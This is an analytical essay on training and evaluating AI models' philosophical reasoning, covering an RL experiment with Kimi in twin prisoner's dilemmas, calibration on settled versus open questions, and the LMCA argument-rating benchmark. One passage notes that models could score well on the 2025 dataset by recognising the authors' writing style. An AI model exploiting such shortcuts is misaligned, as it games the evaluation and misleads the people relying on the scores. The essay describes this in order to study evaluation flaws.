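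*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows how easily training can change a model's view. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on games against a copy of itself. If both players cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Evidential decision theory favours cooperating, because a copy will probably make the same choice. Causal decision theory favours defecting, because it earns one point more than cooperating whatever the copy does.

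In each round, the model made 16 attempts at the same game, and the researchers scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15. Suppose 8 attempts cooperate and 8 defect. A cooperator faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −0.07 points, while a defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though every attempt would get 1 point if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

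Afterwards Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct when the researchers asked in the abstract. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. So training on checkable results can change a model's opinion on an open philosophical question. But this change came from the way the researchers calculated the reward, which compared each attempt with others whose choices it couldn't affect. The change would have been the same even if evidential decision theory were correct.

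### Philosophical questions that science settled

The nearest cases may be questions that people debated as philosophy before scientists settled them. In 1781 Immanuel Kant argued that we know without observation that space obeys Euclid's geometry. General relativity implies that it doesn't, and during an eclipse in 1919 astronomers confirmed the theory's prediction about the bending of starlight. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach doubted that atoms were real, and most remaining doubters accepted that they were after Jean Perrin's experiments around 1908.

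Today's models are trained on text that reports how these debates ended, so asking them whether atoms exist mostly tests recall. A developer could train a model only on text from before 1900 and ask for its credences, but there would still be few questions to use. Suppose the model assigns a credence of 0.7 to each of 20 independent claims. If it is calibrated, about 14 will be true, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. If a second model gave the same credences to claims that are true only half the time, about 10 of its 20 would be true, so the test could easily fail to distinguish it from the calibrated model.

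### Why settled questions may mislead

Even a long list of settled questions might be misleading, because questions that resolve may differ from those that don't. Bertrand Russell observed in 1912 that once definite knowledge of a subject becomes possible, people stop calling it philosophy. Philosophy could therefore be left with the questions on which ordinary good reasoning doesn't work.

For example, suppose there are 200 questions, and a model can't tell which are hard:

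| | Questions | Resolved | Unresolved | Chance that the model's answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.5 |

The model is right on about 77 of the 90 resolved questions, or 86 percent, and on about 63 of the 110 unresolved ones, or 57 percent. If it learns to report 0.86 on every question, it will be calibrated on the resolved questions, which are the only ones a scorer can check, but overconfident by 29 points on the unresolved ones.

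If the model could recognize hard questions, it could learn from the ten that resolved and report 0.5 on the others. A developer could check for this problem by training a model on questions that people settled quickly and testing it on ones that took decades. If calibration is steadily worse on questions that took longer to settle, it is probably even worse on questions that are still open.

Calibration won't carry over if the answer to a question affects whether it resolves. Finding life on another planet would settle that there is life elsewhere in the universe, but we could never search everywhere to show that there isn't. Every resolved question of this kind has the answer "yes", so a model that learned from them would report a credence close to 1 on the unresolved ones too. Similarly, an incompatibilist might think that some philosophical confusions clear up when people notice them,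 while the confusion behind compatibilism survives because it is so appealing. A compatibilist can say the same about incompatibilism, and the settled questions don't show who is right.

### Scoring arguments instead of conclusions

Another way to get feedback on philosophical reasoning is to score how well a model judges arguments. Cooper and colleagues point out that we can say a lot about objections to utilitarianism without knowing whether it is true. An objection about infinite amounts of well-being, for instance, is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for finite cases. Few big debates in philosophy have ended, but both sides usually agree on which arguments are important.

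The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset now contains 560 position texts and 1,461 critiques of them, with 2,140 expert ratings. One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. A better critique, which scored between 0.95 and 1, is that the second premise is really a moral claim, since it implies that her moral beliefs are true.

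The raters score each argument on seven points, including how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target, and how much of the argument is correct. To see whether experts agree, four of them rated the same 52 arguments, and two more rated some of these. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Nearly all the large differences shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters with opposite views about a conclusion largely agreed on how strong the argument for it was.

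This is encouraging, because it suggests that a reward for matching the ratings isn't just a reward for sharing the raters' opinions. But the ratings still depend partly on opinion. Some critiques simply deny a contested premise, such as that God exists, so the rater has to judge the premise. Others rely on an imagined case, and one of the three large disagreements that remained was about how convincing such a case was. The experts were also a small group, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. The results might differ with other raters.

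In the 2025 version of the dataset, a model could also get a good score by recognizing the researchers' writing style, without following the argument. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong.

Epoch AI describes the current LMCA score as 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the estimated ceiling is about 85. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that the best models were well below this ceiling, but expected models to start approaching it in about a year. Claude Opus 5 leads the whole index with a score of 73.6. LMCA makes up 60 percent of the index, so even with full marks on the other two benchmarks, the model must have scored at least 56 on LMCA.

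A correlation measures whether a model's ratings of arguments have the same order and relative spacing as the expert's, but not whether they are at the right level. A model that halved all its ratings would get the same score. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) instead uses a loss based on the distance between each rating and the expert's, which would penalize the halving. However, a model that knows little can do fairly well on this loss by always giving the average rating.

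LMCA also tests more directly whether skills carry over from checkable subjects to philosophy. In 2025, models' rankings on LMCA roughly matched their rankings on general ability, which supports the idea that they do. But letting the same model reason at length before rating sometimes improved its performance and sometimes worsened it. Cooper and colleagues guess that this is because models learn such reasoning mostly from mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't transfer to conceptual questions. Scores have risen steadily since then, so the guess may be out of date, but the rise alone doesn't show whether the new skill came from checkable subjects or from something closer to philosophy.

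### From arguments to credences

Judging arguments well limits which credences make sense. A model that considers an objection to compatibilism decisive shouldn't keep a credence of 0.95 in compatibilism. But refuting one argument for a view often doesn't refute the view. The argument about Aunt Dahlia fails, but there may be another way to derive an "ought" from an "is".

A model also needs starting odds to turn ratings into a credence. Suppose two models give every argument about compatibilism the same rating. The arguments for it multiply its odds by 6 and the arguments against it divide them by 4, so together they multiply the odds by 1.5. The model that starts at even odds ends with a credence of 0.60, and the one that starts at 1 to 9 ends at 0.14.

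The model must also decide how much the arguments overlap. The factor of 6 might come from two arguments, with factors of 3 and 2, which both rely on Frankfurt's example of the man who couldn't have done otherwise. If the second argument adds nothing to the first, the odds are multiplied by only 3/4, and the model that started at even odds should end at a credence of 0.43. LMCA's ratings cover arguments one at a time, so they don't reward judging the overlap correctly. They also don't show how much to allow for good arguments nobody has thought of yet.

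Expert ratings of arguments could still improve the tests of stability, which don't distinguish a model persuaded by good arguments from one persuaded by eloquent ones. A scorer could show a model arguments that experts have already rated and check that its credence moves further in response to the strong ones. But two models that start with credences of 0.5 and 0.1 about free will could both respond perfectly to every argument and get the same score while still disagreeing.
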